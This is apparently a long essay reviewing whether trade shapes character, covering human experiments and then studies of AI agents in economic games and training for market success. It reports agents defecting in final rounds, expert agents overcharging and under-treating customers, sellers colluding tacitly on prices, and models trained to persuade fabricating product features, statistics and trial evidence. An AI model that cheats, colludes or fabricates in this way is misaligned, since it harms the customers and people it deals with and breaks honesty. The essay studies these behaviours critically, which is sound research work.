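Chen and Reinhart, in *Markets and morality*, studied competition instead of trade. In 2009 they paid 180 online workers to type out a machine translation of *The Wealth of Nations* into Tagalog, which the workers couldn't read. Half were paid for their own accuracy and half competed in a tournament. The researchers then asked some of them whether they would push a man in front of a trolley to save five others. Of those in the tournament, 13 per cent said yes, compared with 47 per cent of the rest, though unwillingness to push the man is a strange measure of the probity Smith had in mind. The tournament made people in poorer countries less willing to sacrifice one life for five and people in richer countries more willing. This might support the idea that competition affects people differently depending on their country's stage of development,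 but each worker saw only one version of the problem, so the groups were small even before the researchers divided them by country.

### Fifty pounds of shares

In field experiments, researchers can follow people for weeks instead of minutes. Before Israel's 2015 election, one team gave 1,036 Jewish Israelis about $50 or $100 worth of an Israeli or Palestinian stock and compared them with 309 who got none. Each week for up to seven weeks, the new investors could keep their portfolio as it was or trade up to a tenth of it. Anyone who didn't register a decision lost that tenth.

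In *Financial market exposure increases generalized trust*, Jha, Shayo and Weiss (2025) report that 24 per cent of the comparison group said most people can be trusted. The figure was about 6 percentage points higher among people given stocks, with an uncertainty range of roughly half a point to 11 points. Trust rose just as much among people whose stock had fallen, although the researchers had expected the effect to depend on making money.

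An earlier paper by Jha and Shayo on the same trial found that the stocks also increased support for parties that favoured peace negotiations. They attribute this to investors learning what conflict would cost them. This is deterrence again, since a voter may dislike the other side as much as ever and still not want a war that would lower the value of his shares.

*How Markets Shape Values and Political Preferences*, by Margalit and Shayo, reports a similar experiment in England, where investing moved people to the right on economic questions. According to the researchers' VoxEU summary, *How financial markets shape social values and political views*, 1,560 of the 2,700 participants received £50 to invest over six weeks. Some bought real shares, some invested pretend money, and some bought assets tied to the results of American sports teams. The sports assets were as exciting and risky as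 shares, but participants learned nothing about companies from them.

Investing in real shares moved people's views on inequality, redistribution and the role of luck by 11 to 14 per cent of the gap between Labour and Conservative voters, and the shift largely persisted a year later. Sports assets had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance, and pretend money had no detectable effect. Investors also became more confident that ordinary people can succeed in the market, but their risk tolerance hardly changed. Familiarity with the stock market therefore explains the result better than excitement about winning and losing.

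These trials provide good evidence that a financial stake can change people's opinions, and weaker evidence that it changes their character. An investor who logs on once a week never meets the people he trades with and has no opportunity to cheat them. Whether success depends on luck is partly a question of fact, so an investor who changes his mind about it may just have learned something or adopted a mistaken belief that flatters him.

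Even the trust result is ambiguous. Peysakhovich and Rand asked a similar question after their games and treated the answers as a sign of how kindly people themselves behave. Jha and colleagues think such answers reflect what people believe about others. On their reading, the investors learned that strangers can be reliable. That is different from becoming reliable themselves, since the same knowledge would be useful to someone who cheats people.

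Such beliefs may change very easily. *The Causal Effect of Market Priming on Trust* reports that laboratory participants trusted anonymous strangers more in a game after seeing phrases about markets and trade. A few phrases can't have given anyone practice in trading, so they presumably reminded people of what they already thought.

### Markets that people didn't choose

The Oromo herders who lived near a market cooperated more, but a market town may also have schools and police, which could explain the difference. *Market Exposure, Civic Values, and Rules* (Rustagi, 2024) reports that these markets grew out of military camps, whose founders chose the sites for defence, not trade. The study also compares people from the same clan, who share much of their history.

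Rustagi's most informative comparison is between kinds of market. The herders mainly trade livestock, and the seller of a cow usually knows more about its health than the buyer. Living near a market without this problem had no effect on civic values. If schools or police explained the result, the effect would presumably have appeared near both kinds of market. Rustagi's explanation is that people who deal briefly with strangers, and could easily be cheated, start to demand honesty and punish dishonesty. This complicates Hirschman's suggestion that lasting ties are what improve people's morals. Such ties may make a herder loyal to his regular partners, but his community's concern for honesty in general may come from the risk of being cheated.

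Adults can apparently change too. *Doux Commerce*, a study of the United States between 1850 and 1920, measures how counties' access to markets changed as railways and population grew. Better access increased tolerance, trust and concern for people outside the family, and shifted cooperation away from relatives. Migrants to more commercial places adapted quickly, especially those exposed to commerce. If people learned market norms only as children, migrants should have changed much more slowly. But they may have been copying their new neighbours rather than learning from trading themselves.

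Commercial institutions can also do damage if people lack the means to use them. Fabbri's *Property rights and prosocial behavior* looked at villages seven years after a reform formalised land rights. Trust and cooperation had risen in villages with paved roads, where people could reach the new courts and offices. Both had fallen in isolated villages, apparently because people there thought the reform let the wealthy pick whichever authority suited them.

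The trial that comes closest to testing Montesquieu's claim is in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In *Markets and the Making of 'Modern' Sensibilities?*, Jaravel, Ngoma and colleagues (2022) planned to study villagers chosen by lottery to receive a weekly motorbike taxi to the largest market in the city of Kananga, where they can buy and sell. Even this trial changes more than how much people trade, since the taxi also takes them to a city. The project's title on the American Economic Association's 2026 conference programme covered access to churches as well as markets.

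### What each mechanism needs from the learner

If trading does change how people behave, it could do so in several ways that require very different things of the learner.

| Mechanism | What changes | What the learner must have |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | A rule of thumb | Limited attention, and responses that practice can alter |
| Internalised norm | What feels right | A need for approval, and a readiness to adopt other people's standards |
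| Learning where one's interest lies | Beliefs about what pays | A stake in the outcome, and the ability to learn from evidence |
| Crowding out | The strength of a moral motive | A moral motive to begin with, which rewards and penalties can weaken |

Habit depends on not thinking through every choice. A shopkeeper with two hundred customers a day doesn't ask himself each time whether he could safely give the wrong change. He gives the right change because he always does, even to the one customer who would never have noticed an error. With unlimited attention, he might have spotted that customer. Habit also depends on practice having a lasting effect on the person. The nearest counterpart in an AI model is training.

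Peysakhovich and Rand have some evidence that norms played a part as well as habit. In a second experiment, 122 people played the repeated games and then versions of the third-party punishment game. As onlookers, people from the cooperative environment spent more on punishing selfishness. They hadn't practised this in the first stage, so a habit of cooperating doesn't explain it well. They might have come to regard cooperation as something people owe each other. The effect was again clear only among people who relied on intuition.

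Ricard's merchant starts behaving well to avoid the bad opinion of people who might lend to him. If he cares about their opinion only because of the loans, he will stop behaving well when he no longer needs to borrow, but if he also wants to be well thought of for its own sake, as Smith believed nearly everyone does, he has a reason to continue. After ten years of pretending to be honest, he may even want to deserve his reputation, and his good behavior would then come from his character rather than from deterrence. None of the experiments lasted long enough to observe that change.

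Learning where one's interest lies is much less demanding. A calculating agent can do it, and probably better than most people. This is how Steuart's prince had to learn that plundering a clothier would reduce his own revenue. The economists Iris Bohnet and Yael Baytelman, whose work Peysakhovich and Rand discuss, found that communication, punishment or repeated play with the same partner made people more trusting and trustworthy, almost entirely by changing what they expected of each other. That gain can disappear as soon as the expectations change.

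Crowding out works against the other mechanisms. The economist Samuel Bowles's book *The Moral Economy* (2016) is subtitled *Why Good Incentives Are No Substitute for Good Citizens*. One reason they may be no substitute is that an incentive can weaken the moral motive it was supposed to reinforce. The fair-minded agent from the trading model could gain 60 by seizing its partner's goods, but its v of −30 makes seizure worth only 30 to it. If the authorities add a fine of 20 and the agent's scruple survives, seizure is worth 10. But if the agent starts to think of the fine as the price of stealing, and v rises to 0, seizure is worth 40, more than before the fine. If the authorities then abolish the fine and the scruple doesn't return, seizure is worth 60.

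Peysakhovich and Rand cite several experiments that count against their own result. Bohnet and Baytelman found that their incentives, if anything, weakened the part of trust that didn't depend on expectations. In another study, people who played with strangers under a reputation system were less trusting afterwards. Holger Herz and Dmitry Taubinsky found that experience of highly competitive markets caused a large and lasting drop in people's concern for fairness in the ultimatum game. Nobody has yet explained why some incentives build cooperative habits and others weaken them.

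If an agent's v is already 0, its partners can't make it worse by threatening it with fines, because it has no scruples to lose.

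## How do AI agents behave when they trade repeatedly?

To test whether AI agents have any scruples to lose, researchers can have them play the games that anthropologists used in villages. The results have some practical importance because Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect agents to search, haggle and buy on people's behalf, since they make all three much cheaper. In the experiments below, the agents' weights stay fixed, so earlier dealings can affect their behavior only through their context.

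### Do they already calculate?

Some language models answer immediately, while others, usually called reasoning models, first write out their reasoning at length. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) tested whether this reasoning makes a model less generous. They began with a single round of a four-player public goods game. Contributions are doubled and split equally among all four players, so a contributor gets back only 50 cents of each dollar they put in. OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered immediately, but in 33 when it had to go through fifteen reasoning steps first.

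They then compared pairs of models from four developers, one that answered at once and one that reasoned.

| Models (without / with reasoning) | Dictator gift (%) | Contributed to public good (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o / o1 | 50 / 42 | 96 / 20 |
| Google Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 47 / 30 | 100 / 2 |
| DeepSeek V3 / R1 | 49 / 28 | 23 / 0 |
| Anthropic Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off / on | 41 / 32 | 99 / 93 |

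This looks like the pattern Rand and others describe in people, who give on impulse but keep the money after thinking about it. But the reasoning models still gave away 28 to 42 per cent in the dictator game, about as much as students do or more. GPT-4o also wrote its own reasoning steps, and in one trial the last was to "ensure self-interest", which added a selfish aim that arithmetic alone does not supply.

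In the ultimatum game, the OpenAI and Google models were willing to accept a tenth of the stake or less, far below the minimum that students demand. The same models were generous with their own money, so their behavior doesn't fit a simple picture of either greed or fairness.

These models are now old, and newer ones behave differently. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had six models play a prisoner's dilemma for 20 rounds. If both players cooperated, each got 5 points, and if both defected, each got 3. If only one defected, the defector got 7 and the cooperator got 2. The three newer models, all reasoning models, cooperated in 52 to 57 per cent of rounds. Of the three older, non-reasoning models, Claude 3.5 cooperated in 57 per cent and GPT-4o in 43 per cent. Reasoning had not made the newer generation less cooperative.

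The two studies are consistent. A player gains by free-riding in a game played once, but in a game of 20 rounds it can lose the partner's goodwill by doing so, and an agent that works this out will cooperate for as long as the partner does. The newer models cooperated 91 per cent of the time with a scripted partner who rewarded cooperation and forgave lapses, and 18 per cent of the time with a partner who cooperated just often enough to keep them trying.

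A second game in the study tests more directly whether a model calculates. In the "harmony game", cooperating pays best whatever the other player does, so a player has no reason to defect. The older models cooperated only about 60 per cent of the time. GPT-4o explained one choice by its partner's competitive reputation, which should have made no difference. The newer models cooperated every time, so for them, at least, the premise that AI agents already calculate holds up in simple games.

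Agents that calculate equally well can still have different goals. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran 25 models through 38 games. The models did about equally well in games of coordination and strategic depth, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for OpenAI's small GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Which company made the model explained more of this variation than its size or whether it reasoned. Cooperation also changed between models from the same company. It fell from 50 per cent in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent in GPT-5 Nano, while in Google's Flash models it rose from 8 per cent to 57 per cent over a similar period. Whatever caused these changes happened during development, before the models had played any rounds.

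Some models behave like traders even when there is no market. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) describes a task without money or trading, in which agents could help each other without losing anything themselves. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5-mini began to treat information as something to sell, and o3 used terms such as "leverage" and "bargaining position" 373 times in its private notes. Montesquieu thought people learned this habit only by living in a commercial nation.

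### The twentieth round

The last round should separate calculating agents from fair-minded ones. When de Melo and colleagues paired models with the generous partner, GPT-5.2 always defected in the twentieth and last round, while Claude 4.6 never did. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the researchers had introduced the partner as cooperative. Otherwise, its choice depended partly on the partner's computer-drawn facial expression.

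GPT-5.2 therefore closely matches the trading model's calculating agent, which has a v of 0. Claude 4.6 gave up 2 points by not defecting, so it acted as though its v were −2 or lower. The scruple measured here is very small, and the points could not be spent on anything.

Affonso found a similar split in ten-round games. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in round ten, while Gemini 3 Pro stayed above 54 per cent until round nine and then dropped to zero. Human players usually cooperate between 10 and 20 per cent of the time by the end. The 57 per cent may understate Claude's tendency to cooperate at the end, because some of its scripted opponents defected constantly and it almost never cooperated with a player who had just defected. But each of these leading models played each opponent only once per game, and Affonso acknowledges that a model might cooperate in round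 ten simply because it did not reason about the ending.

If a scruple explains Claude's restraint in the last round, Claude did not learn it from the previous nineteen rounds. In Li and Shirado's tests, an earlier version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, cooperated in at least 96 of 100 single-round prisoner's dilemmas, with no history of play. It may also have recognised the game, since the prisoner's dilemma is among the most written-about situations in social science. Li and Shirado were concerned enough about this that they did not tell their agents that a later game would be repeated.

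### Anger on demand

It is harder to test whether AI agents have any passions for trade to calm. Several recent experiments induce something like emotion in language models to see whether it changes their decisions.

The simplest method is to assign each agent an emotion, as *Deal Me Maybe* (2026) did with agents haggling as buyers and sellers. Angry buyers almost never closed a deal. Sellers' emotions mattered less, with deal rates ranging from 6 per cent for angry sellers to 18 per cent for surprised ones. The researchers say they are not making claims about the models' inner states. This caution is sensible, because a model told to be angry may only be writing what an angry customer would say.

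A more interesting method is to change a model's internal activity rather than its instructions. In *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) gave small models descriptions of events that had made people angry, and recorded the pattern of numbers inside the models as they read. They then subtracted the average pattern for events that had caused other emotions from the average for anger. They called the result an "anger direction" and added it to the models' middle layers during trust games, ultimatum games and others. This changed the models' choices, but often unpredictably, and not always in the direction that anger moves people.

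It is also unclear how well they captured anger. In a separate check, they steered one layer at a time and asked the model to name its current emotion from a list. "Anger" was the leading answer at 14 to 29 of 88 layers, depending on the dose, while "fear" led at no more than 7. *Social Priors* (2026) reports a related experiment with a blend of anger, disgust, fear and sadness. Stronger doses led to larger changes in how much models transferred to partners in trust games, but the tests don't establish that any one emotion was responsible.

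These models contain patterns that are linked to words about emotion and can alter how they deal with a partner, so one can't dismiss the word "passion" for AI agents out of hand. But in these experiments the researcher chooses the emotion, sets its strength and switches it off, whereas the passions that worried Rohan arose in princes unprompted, often at the worst moment, and kept working against their interests. To support the argument that trade calms the passions, an experiment would have to show that a model's own anger, provoked by a cheating partner for example, weakens as the model goes on trading.

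The closest evidence comes from *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026), which tested models on a card game where some decks lose money over time. Anger made some models try fewer decks early on but did not reliably affect the quality of their later decisions. The agents played alone, so these results can't be attributed to trade.

In the 20-round games, the older models cooperated more with a partner whose face showed joy after mutual cooperation and regret after exploiting them than with one whose face showed the reverse. Among the newer models, only Gemini 3 still responded measurably to these expressions. The others relied more on what the partner had done.

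### Four experts and four customers

The closest test of repeated exchange is a simulated market in Erlei and Meub's *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026). Eight copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 traded in it, four as experts and four as customers. The customers were like drivers at a garage who know their car is making a noise but not what is wrong with it.

In each round, every customer has either a big problem or a small one, with equal chances, and only the experts can tell which. A big repair costs the expert 6 and fixes either problem, while a small repair costs 2 and fixes only a small problem. Experts post a price for each repair, and each customer picks an expert or stays at home. Customers who pick an expert pay the price whether or not the problem is solved, and gain 10 if it is. A customer who stays at home gets 1.6.

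This gives the expert three ways to cheat. *Under-treatment* is doing a small repair when the problem is big. *Over-treatment* is doing a big repair when the problem is small. *Overcharging* is doing a small repair and billing for a big one. Suppose an expert charges 4 for a small repair and 8 for a big one.

| Problem | What the expert does | Expert earns | Customer ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
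| Big | Big repair, charges 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Big | Under-treats, charges 8 | 6 | −8 |
| Small | Small repair, charges 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Small | Overcharges: small repair, charges 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Small | Over-treats: big repair, charges 8 | 2 | 2 |

An expert who wants only money will therefore do the small repair every time and charge 8. At those prices, a customer loses 3 on average and would do better not to visit the expert. The expert has no reason to over-treat, since overcharging brings in the same money without the cost of the big repair.

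When the agents played a single round, experts always intended to do the small repair and charge for the big one if the researchers gave them no objective or told them to maximise their own payoff. Customers stayed away and the market collapsed. The market worked reliably only when the rules made experts liable for solving the problem, or when the researchers told experts to maximise both sides' joint payoff. In the second case, the experts charged so little that they lost money.

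Erlei and Meub then ran 15 markets of 16 rounds each for every set of conditions. After every round, each agent received a record of its own prices, choices and payoffs so far. Experts cut their prices in the first few rounds, and a large majority of customers entered the market. Trade that had been impossible between strangers became routine, and to that extent Smith and Montesquieu were right about repeated dealing.

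But the experts kept cheating. In half of the markets, customers could recognise an expert from earlier rounds, and in the other half the experts' names changed every round. The table shows how often experts committed each fraud when they had the chance, alongside results from a 2011 experiment in which people played essentially the same game.

| Experts | Under-treated (%), anonymous / recognisable | Overcharged (%), anonymous / recognisable |
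|---|---|---|
| People (2011 experiment) | 73 / 64 | 79 / 62 |
| Agents with no stated objective | 100 / 87 | 62 / 100 |
| Agents told to maximise their own payoff | 100 / 100 | 99 / 95 |
| Agents told to care only about fairness | 2 / 5 | 4 / 21 |
| Agents told to maximise the joint payoff | 6 / 3 | 7 / 7 |

People cheated somewhat less when their customers could recognise them. In the same condition, agents given no objective under-treated less but, on these figures, overcharged more. A separate analysis of what the experts intended, including towards customers who went elsewhere, found that reputation reduced their overcharging by about two percentage points. Either way, reputation had a small effect on honesty over sixteen rounds of trade compared with a one-sentence instruction telling an expert that it cared only about fairness.

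Being able to recognise individual experts did not consistently help customers. When the experts were maximising their own payoff, all the customers in a market together earned 55 over the 16 rounds if experts were recognisable and 160 if they were anonymous. They would have earned 102 by not trading at all. When the experts had no stated objective, customers earned more with recognisable experts (184) than with anonymous ones (103). Erlei and Meub attribute the persistent fraud to the customers, who looked at whether a price was low and gave little weight to what the expert stood to gain by cheating at that price. GPT-5.1 answered every comprehension question about the rules correctly, so it could evidently do the calculations but did not identify which ones mattered. The premise that agents already calculate therefore needs some qualification in a market this complicated.

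### Was this a fair test of Smith?

The experts had less reason than Smith's dealer to protect their reputations. Every agent knew that the game would end after round 16, so selfish agents faced the last-round problem from the start. Each customer's experience was also private, so an expert who cheated one customer lost nothing with the other three. Erlei and Meub say that reputation should make no difference under these assumptions, so the study can't refute Smith. At most it shows that GPT-5.1 did not overlook the last round the way people often do.

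Another obstacle is that some of the cheating, like the stockjobbers' rumours, is hard to trace. A customer can detect under-treatment because the problem is still there, but one who pays 8 and leaves with the problem solved cannot tell whether it was a big one. Reputation can discourage only fraud that somebody notices, and under-treatment was the kind that fell, at least among the agents with no stated objective.

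Even those agents had some instructions, because the researchers told every agent to find a strategy for playing the game and to plan ahead. This may suggest to a model that the point is to win. An AI shop assistant built on the same model but given different instructions might cheat less, or it might cheat more if asked to. Affonso cites research by Köbis and colleagues in which AI agents complied with 79 to 98 per cent of requests to act dishonestly, compared with 42 per cent for human agents.

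The customers in the experiment learned to come in when prices fell. The experts' conduct hardly changed, so there is no change of values to explain.

### Five hundred rounds and a long memory

A fairer test of Smith's mechanism needs an uncertain ending. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) told agents that each round had a 99 per cent chance of leading to another with the same partners, and let them play up to 500 rounds. They used seven openly available models and four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a trust game, and told the agents to aim for the highest long-run total. They varied how many past rounds an agent could see, from none to 80.

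The models cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma between 3 and 82 per cent of the time, depending on the model, when they could see no past rounds, but all seven cooperated at least 99 per cent of the time when they could see just one. This is deterrence as Smith described it, since agents can respond to a defection only if they can see it.

In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation declined as models could see more past rounds. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92 per cent of rounds of the prisoner's dilemma when it could see two past rounds and in 21 per cent when it could see 80. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that a stray defection provokes another in reply, and a long record keeps both in view for dozens of rounds. Smith assumed that frequent dealing gives people more to lose, but it also lets grievances accumulate.

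The models' written reasoning suggests that this was more a fall in d, the weight an agent gives to the future in the trading model, than a rise in v, the satisfaction of hurting the partner. It therefore seems not to have been a grudge, a passion that trade had inflamed. With longer records, words about trust, cooperation and the long term became much rarer, while words such as "betray" and "risk" stayed about as frequent. Counting words is a rough method, and a model's written reasons may not determine its choice. Still, having the models write out reasons often reduced cooperation. In the game where this made the most difference to Llama-3.3-70B, with 80 rounds in view, the model always cooperated when it answered directly and 7 per cent of the time when it reasoned first.

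Two further experiments show that the change came from the record of past rounds the agents saw. In the first, the researchers paired copies of the same model, with identical weights, and showed one copy two past rounds and the other 80. The copy that saw 80 cooperated less, by 28 percentage points for Llama-4-Scout. In the second, they kept the record at 80 rounds but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds in which both sides had cooperated. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tried.

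### Other rules, other behaviour

The rules of a market can change agents' behaviour as much as the history can. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) gave four buyers and four sellers the same values and costs every time and changed only how they traded. With perfect matching, the group could gain 120 per period. Agents achieved 89 per cent of that when they submitted sealed bids and a central rule matched them, and 56 per cent when they bargained in random pairs.

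The two markets also divided the gains very differently. Buyers took 84 per cent of the gains when sellers posted the prices, but only 14 per cent when buyers posted them, so the side that set the prices gave most of the gains away in both markets. An observer of either market might have thought that side remarkably generous, but both markets used the same models with the same instructions, so the models' values need not have changed.

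Agents that deal with each other repeatedly can also learn to cooperate at somebody else's expense. Erlei and Meub cite two simulations (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer 2024; Deshpande and Jacobson 2026) in which competing sellers run by language models tended towards tacit collusion, keeping their prices up without any explicit agreement. The same mechanism keeps Smith's dealer honest. A seller who undercuts a rival today can expect the rival to undercut him tomorrow, so both refrain and customers pay more. Erlei and Meub's own experts cut their prices instead, so collusion isn't inevitable.

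Collusion could become more likely if many firms use the same model. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) covers all 276 pairings of 23 models, including each model with itself, and reports that models with similar internal workings cooperate more with each other. Its games involved sharing and guessing rather than setting prices, but two sellers that cooperate easily over a public good may also cooperate easily over a price. Commerce would then be gentle between sellers, but it would not benefit customers as Montesquieu hoped.

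### The reset test

None of these studies shows an agent coming to value fair dealing because it has traded, though most weren't designed to test for that. An experimenter could test for it by adapting Peysakhovich and Rand's two-stage design.

One group of agents would trade for a few hundred rounds in a market where honesty is profitable, with public reputations and no known last round, while a second group would trade in a market where cheating is profitable. Each agent would then meet a stranger once and have a chance to take money without being traced. The experimenter would vary the sum to detect both weak and strong scruples, and would run this final game twice, once with the record of past dealings still in the agent's context and once with it deleted.

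If the agents from the honest market are fairer to the stranger while they still have their records, deterrence wouldn't explain it, because the stranger can't reward or punish them. They might be carrying over a habit, or their records might have led them to expect strangers to be honest. Making the final round a dictator game would help separate these explanations, because the other player makes no choice in that game.

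Once the experimenter deletes the record, the agents from the honest and dishonest markets will almost certainly behave alike. A model with the same weights and the same input text produces the same spread of answers, whatever it did yesterday, so neither agent differs from a copy that has never traded. The test is still worth running because agents often store information outside the record. An agent that saves notes to a file has not been reset until the experimenter deletes the notes too. If the agents still differ after that, somebody has probably retrained the model.

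By the same reasoning, a copy that has never traded but is given another agent's record will act as if it had lived through those rounds, as Liu and colleagues' agents did with invented ones. For an agent with fixed weights, having traded honestly for years is the same as having read an account of doing so. A Dutch merchant, by contrast, would have kept what trading taught him even if his ledgers burned, and an apprentice could not have acquired it just by being given them.

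Liu and colleagues have come closest to a reset, in a setting where their agents could see no past rounds. The agents still expected to meet again, so it wasn't a true one-shot game. In the trust game, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every round when it could see the previous one, but in only 0.2 per cent of rounds when it could see none. That figure includes rounds it played after hundreds of others with the same partner.

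## What happens when AI agents are trained or selected for market success?

An agent with fixed weights loses what it learned from honest deals if someone deletes its record of them. Training changes the weights, so its effects remain after the record is deleted. If developers train agents on the results of buying and selling, commerce could form an agent's character in something like the old sense, with lasting effects like those of habit in people.

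Commerce could also change AI agents as a group without retraining any of them. Suppose a hundred shops use AI sales agents, fifty running model A and fifty running model B. A shop with B sells 56 items for every 44 that a shop with A sells. Each year, enough shops switch that each model's share of the shops matches its share of the previous year's sales. After one year 56 shops use B, after five years 77 do, and after ten years 92 do. If B is also the less honest model, sales agents have become less honest on average, although both models behave as they did at the start. Developers select in the same way when they withdraw a model that few customers want.

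Training AI agents for market success strengthens whatever behavior wins customers, and selection keeps the models that win them. Either process can make agents more or less honest, depending on whether honesty helps make the sale.

### Selling to Dorothy

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The title comes from an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who used Moloch, a god said to have demanded child sacrifice, as a name for competition that leaves everyone worse off (Language Log, *"Moloch's bargain"?*, 2025).

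The models had three tasks. In the sales task, a model wrote a one-paragraph pitch for an electronic product based on its Amazon description. In the election task, it wrote a campaign statement based on a real candidate's biography, and in the social media task, it wrote a post about a news article. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the source in every task. They used 1,024 items per task for training and a different 1,024 for testing.

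OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played an audience of twenty characters with short biographies. The paper's examples include Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. Each character read two competing messages, wrote down its thoughts and chose one of the messages.

El and Zou then trained the models in two ways. In *rejection fine-tuning*, they trained the model to produce whichever of the two messages most of the characters preferred, along with the reasoning that had led to it. In *text feedback*, they also trained the model to predict what each character had thought of both messages.

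The larger GPT-4o evaluated every message for misconduct. It assessed whether each sales pitch was likely to count as unfair or deceptive trading. "Disinformation" meant any number or statistic missing from the source. When people checked 20 of the verdicts on sales pitches, they agreed with 18.

The table shows the percentage of messages that GPT-4o flagged before and after training with text feedback.

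| Misconduct | Qwen, before / after | Llama, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.9 / 1.3 | 2.3 / 2.6 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7 / 7.2 | 5.1 / 6.4 |
| Elections: populist language | 26.7 / 29.9 | 23.0 / 25.0 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7 / 4.8 | 7.8 / 5.5 |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe acts | 1.6 / 1.9 | 1.0 / 1.4 |

In one example, the untrained model's pitch for a watch case did not mention what the case was made of. After training with text feedback, the model advertised the case's "soft and flexible silicone material", which was not in the product description. In another example, a post gave the death toll of a bombing in Quetta as 80 instead of at least 78.

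The trained models wrote these messages about products and events that were not in their training data. They had no record of past customers in their context, so deleting such a record would have made no difference. Something like commerce had lastingly changed their conduct, though not in the way Ricard promised.

### Three pitches in a thousand

In their abstract, El and Zou report that a 6.3 per cent increase in sales came with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but they come from different training runs. After rejection fine-tuning, Llama won 56.3 per cent of its contests against the version without that training, 6.3 points above an even split, and its deceptive pitches rose by only 5.7 per cent. The 14.0 per cent rise came after training with text feedback, which raised sales by 5.9 points.

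The 14.0 per cent is also a relative increase. The share of deceptive pitches rose from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent, or from about 23 in 1,024 to about 27. GPT-4o judged the pitches in three runs, and the whole increase comes from one of them. In the other two, it flagged exactly the same share before and after training.

The social media result is more solid. The same training run raised Qwen's engagement by 7.5 points and its disinformation by 188.6 per cent. The number of posts with invented figures rose from about 17 to about 49, and GPT-4o's three runs gave nearly identical results.

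Even this increase depends heavily on the baseline. El and Zou repeated the study with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and place of residence. The untrained Qwen's instructions didn't mention the audience, so its rate of disinformation should have stayed about the same, but it was 2.7 per cent instead of 1.7. A rise from 2.7 to 4.8 per cent is an increase of 77 per cent, less than half the headline figure.

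The link between success and misconduct was also weaker with the second audience. The trained models won by similar or larger margins. Averaged over both models and both training methods, deceptive pitches rose by 18 per cent and populist language by 19 per cent, but disinformation in elections did not change, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by about 6 per cent. With the original audience, Qwen gained at most half a point in sales, while its deceptive pitches rose by 40 to 57 per cent.

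El and Zou compared the trained models only with the untrained ones, so some of the increase may come from fine-tuning itself rather than from competition. It would have been useful to include a model trained on pitches picked at random, which would have gone through the same process without any pressure to sell. A Language Log reader complained of "spurious precision", which seems fair. The study gives good reason to think that training for approval can make a model less truthful, but it doesn't establish how much less truthful a model becomes for a given gain in sales.

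### Customers who never open the box

The simulated customers chose between pitches but never received the product, so none of them could discover that the watch case wasn't silicone, return it or warn a friend. El and Zou therefore trained their sellers in a market without the risk of losing future business, which Smith thought made dealers honest. We can infer little from their result about training in a market where customers come back.

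El and Zou also tested some of Llama's pitches on people. In 925 choices, participants preferred the trained model's description 56.2 per cent of the time, very close to the simulated result. But the participants also had only the descriptions to judge by, and the test doesn't show that they preferred the trained model's pitches because of the false claims. El and Zou suggest that real users might penalise fabrication, because they can draw on other knowledge.

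They also point out that AI assistants may soon do much of the buying. A seller trained on simulated customers would then meet much the same customers in the market, which makes the simulation more realistic. But unlike Dorothy, an AI assistant could look up the manufacturer's specifications before paying.

### Prosecutors at the Old Bailey

The closest later study tested courtroom persuasion instead of sales. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) used 1,221 criminal trials heard at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. A small model acted as the prosecutor and had three turns to convince a juror, played by a larger model. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could count how many of its claims were made up.

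They trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a numerical reward strengthens the behaviour that earned it. The reward depended almost entirely on how far the juror's belief moved towards conviction. Before training, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model raised a stubborn juror's belief in guilt from 10 per cent to 59 per cent on average. After training, it raised that belief to 96 per cent, but it also went from about one fabricated claim per trial to more than six. That is a much larger effect than El and Zou found, and it appeared in both sizes of model that the team mainly studied.

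Wei and colleagues also tested whether the models knew that their claims were false, by extracting fabricated claims and asking the model, outside the argument, whether each was true. As training went on, the fabrications became more obvious, but the models became worse at recognising a given fabrication. Some of what looks like lying may therefore be a failure to keep track of the evidence. This failure is as dangerous to a defendant as lying, but it is a different defect of character, and unlike lying, it would not be fixed by honest intentions.

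Bargaining gives a similar result. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to haggle over goods such as rice and soap, with its share of the gains as the only reward. Another model rated its honesty on a scale from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpfulness against its own interest). Training as a seller lowered the rating by up to 0.72 points. One trained seller pushed the average price above what the goods were worth to the buyer, so the buyer lost money. When the researchers trained buyer and seller together, the pair closed fewer deals and gained less in total than before.

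No one in this experiment rewarded lying. But each negotiation was separate, and the agents did not remember earlier ones, so a deceived buyer could not take its business elsewhere next time.

### Can training teach fairness?

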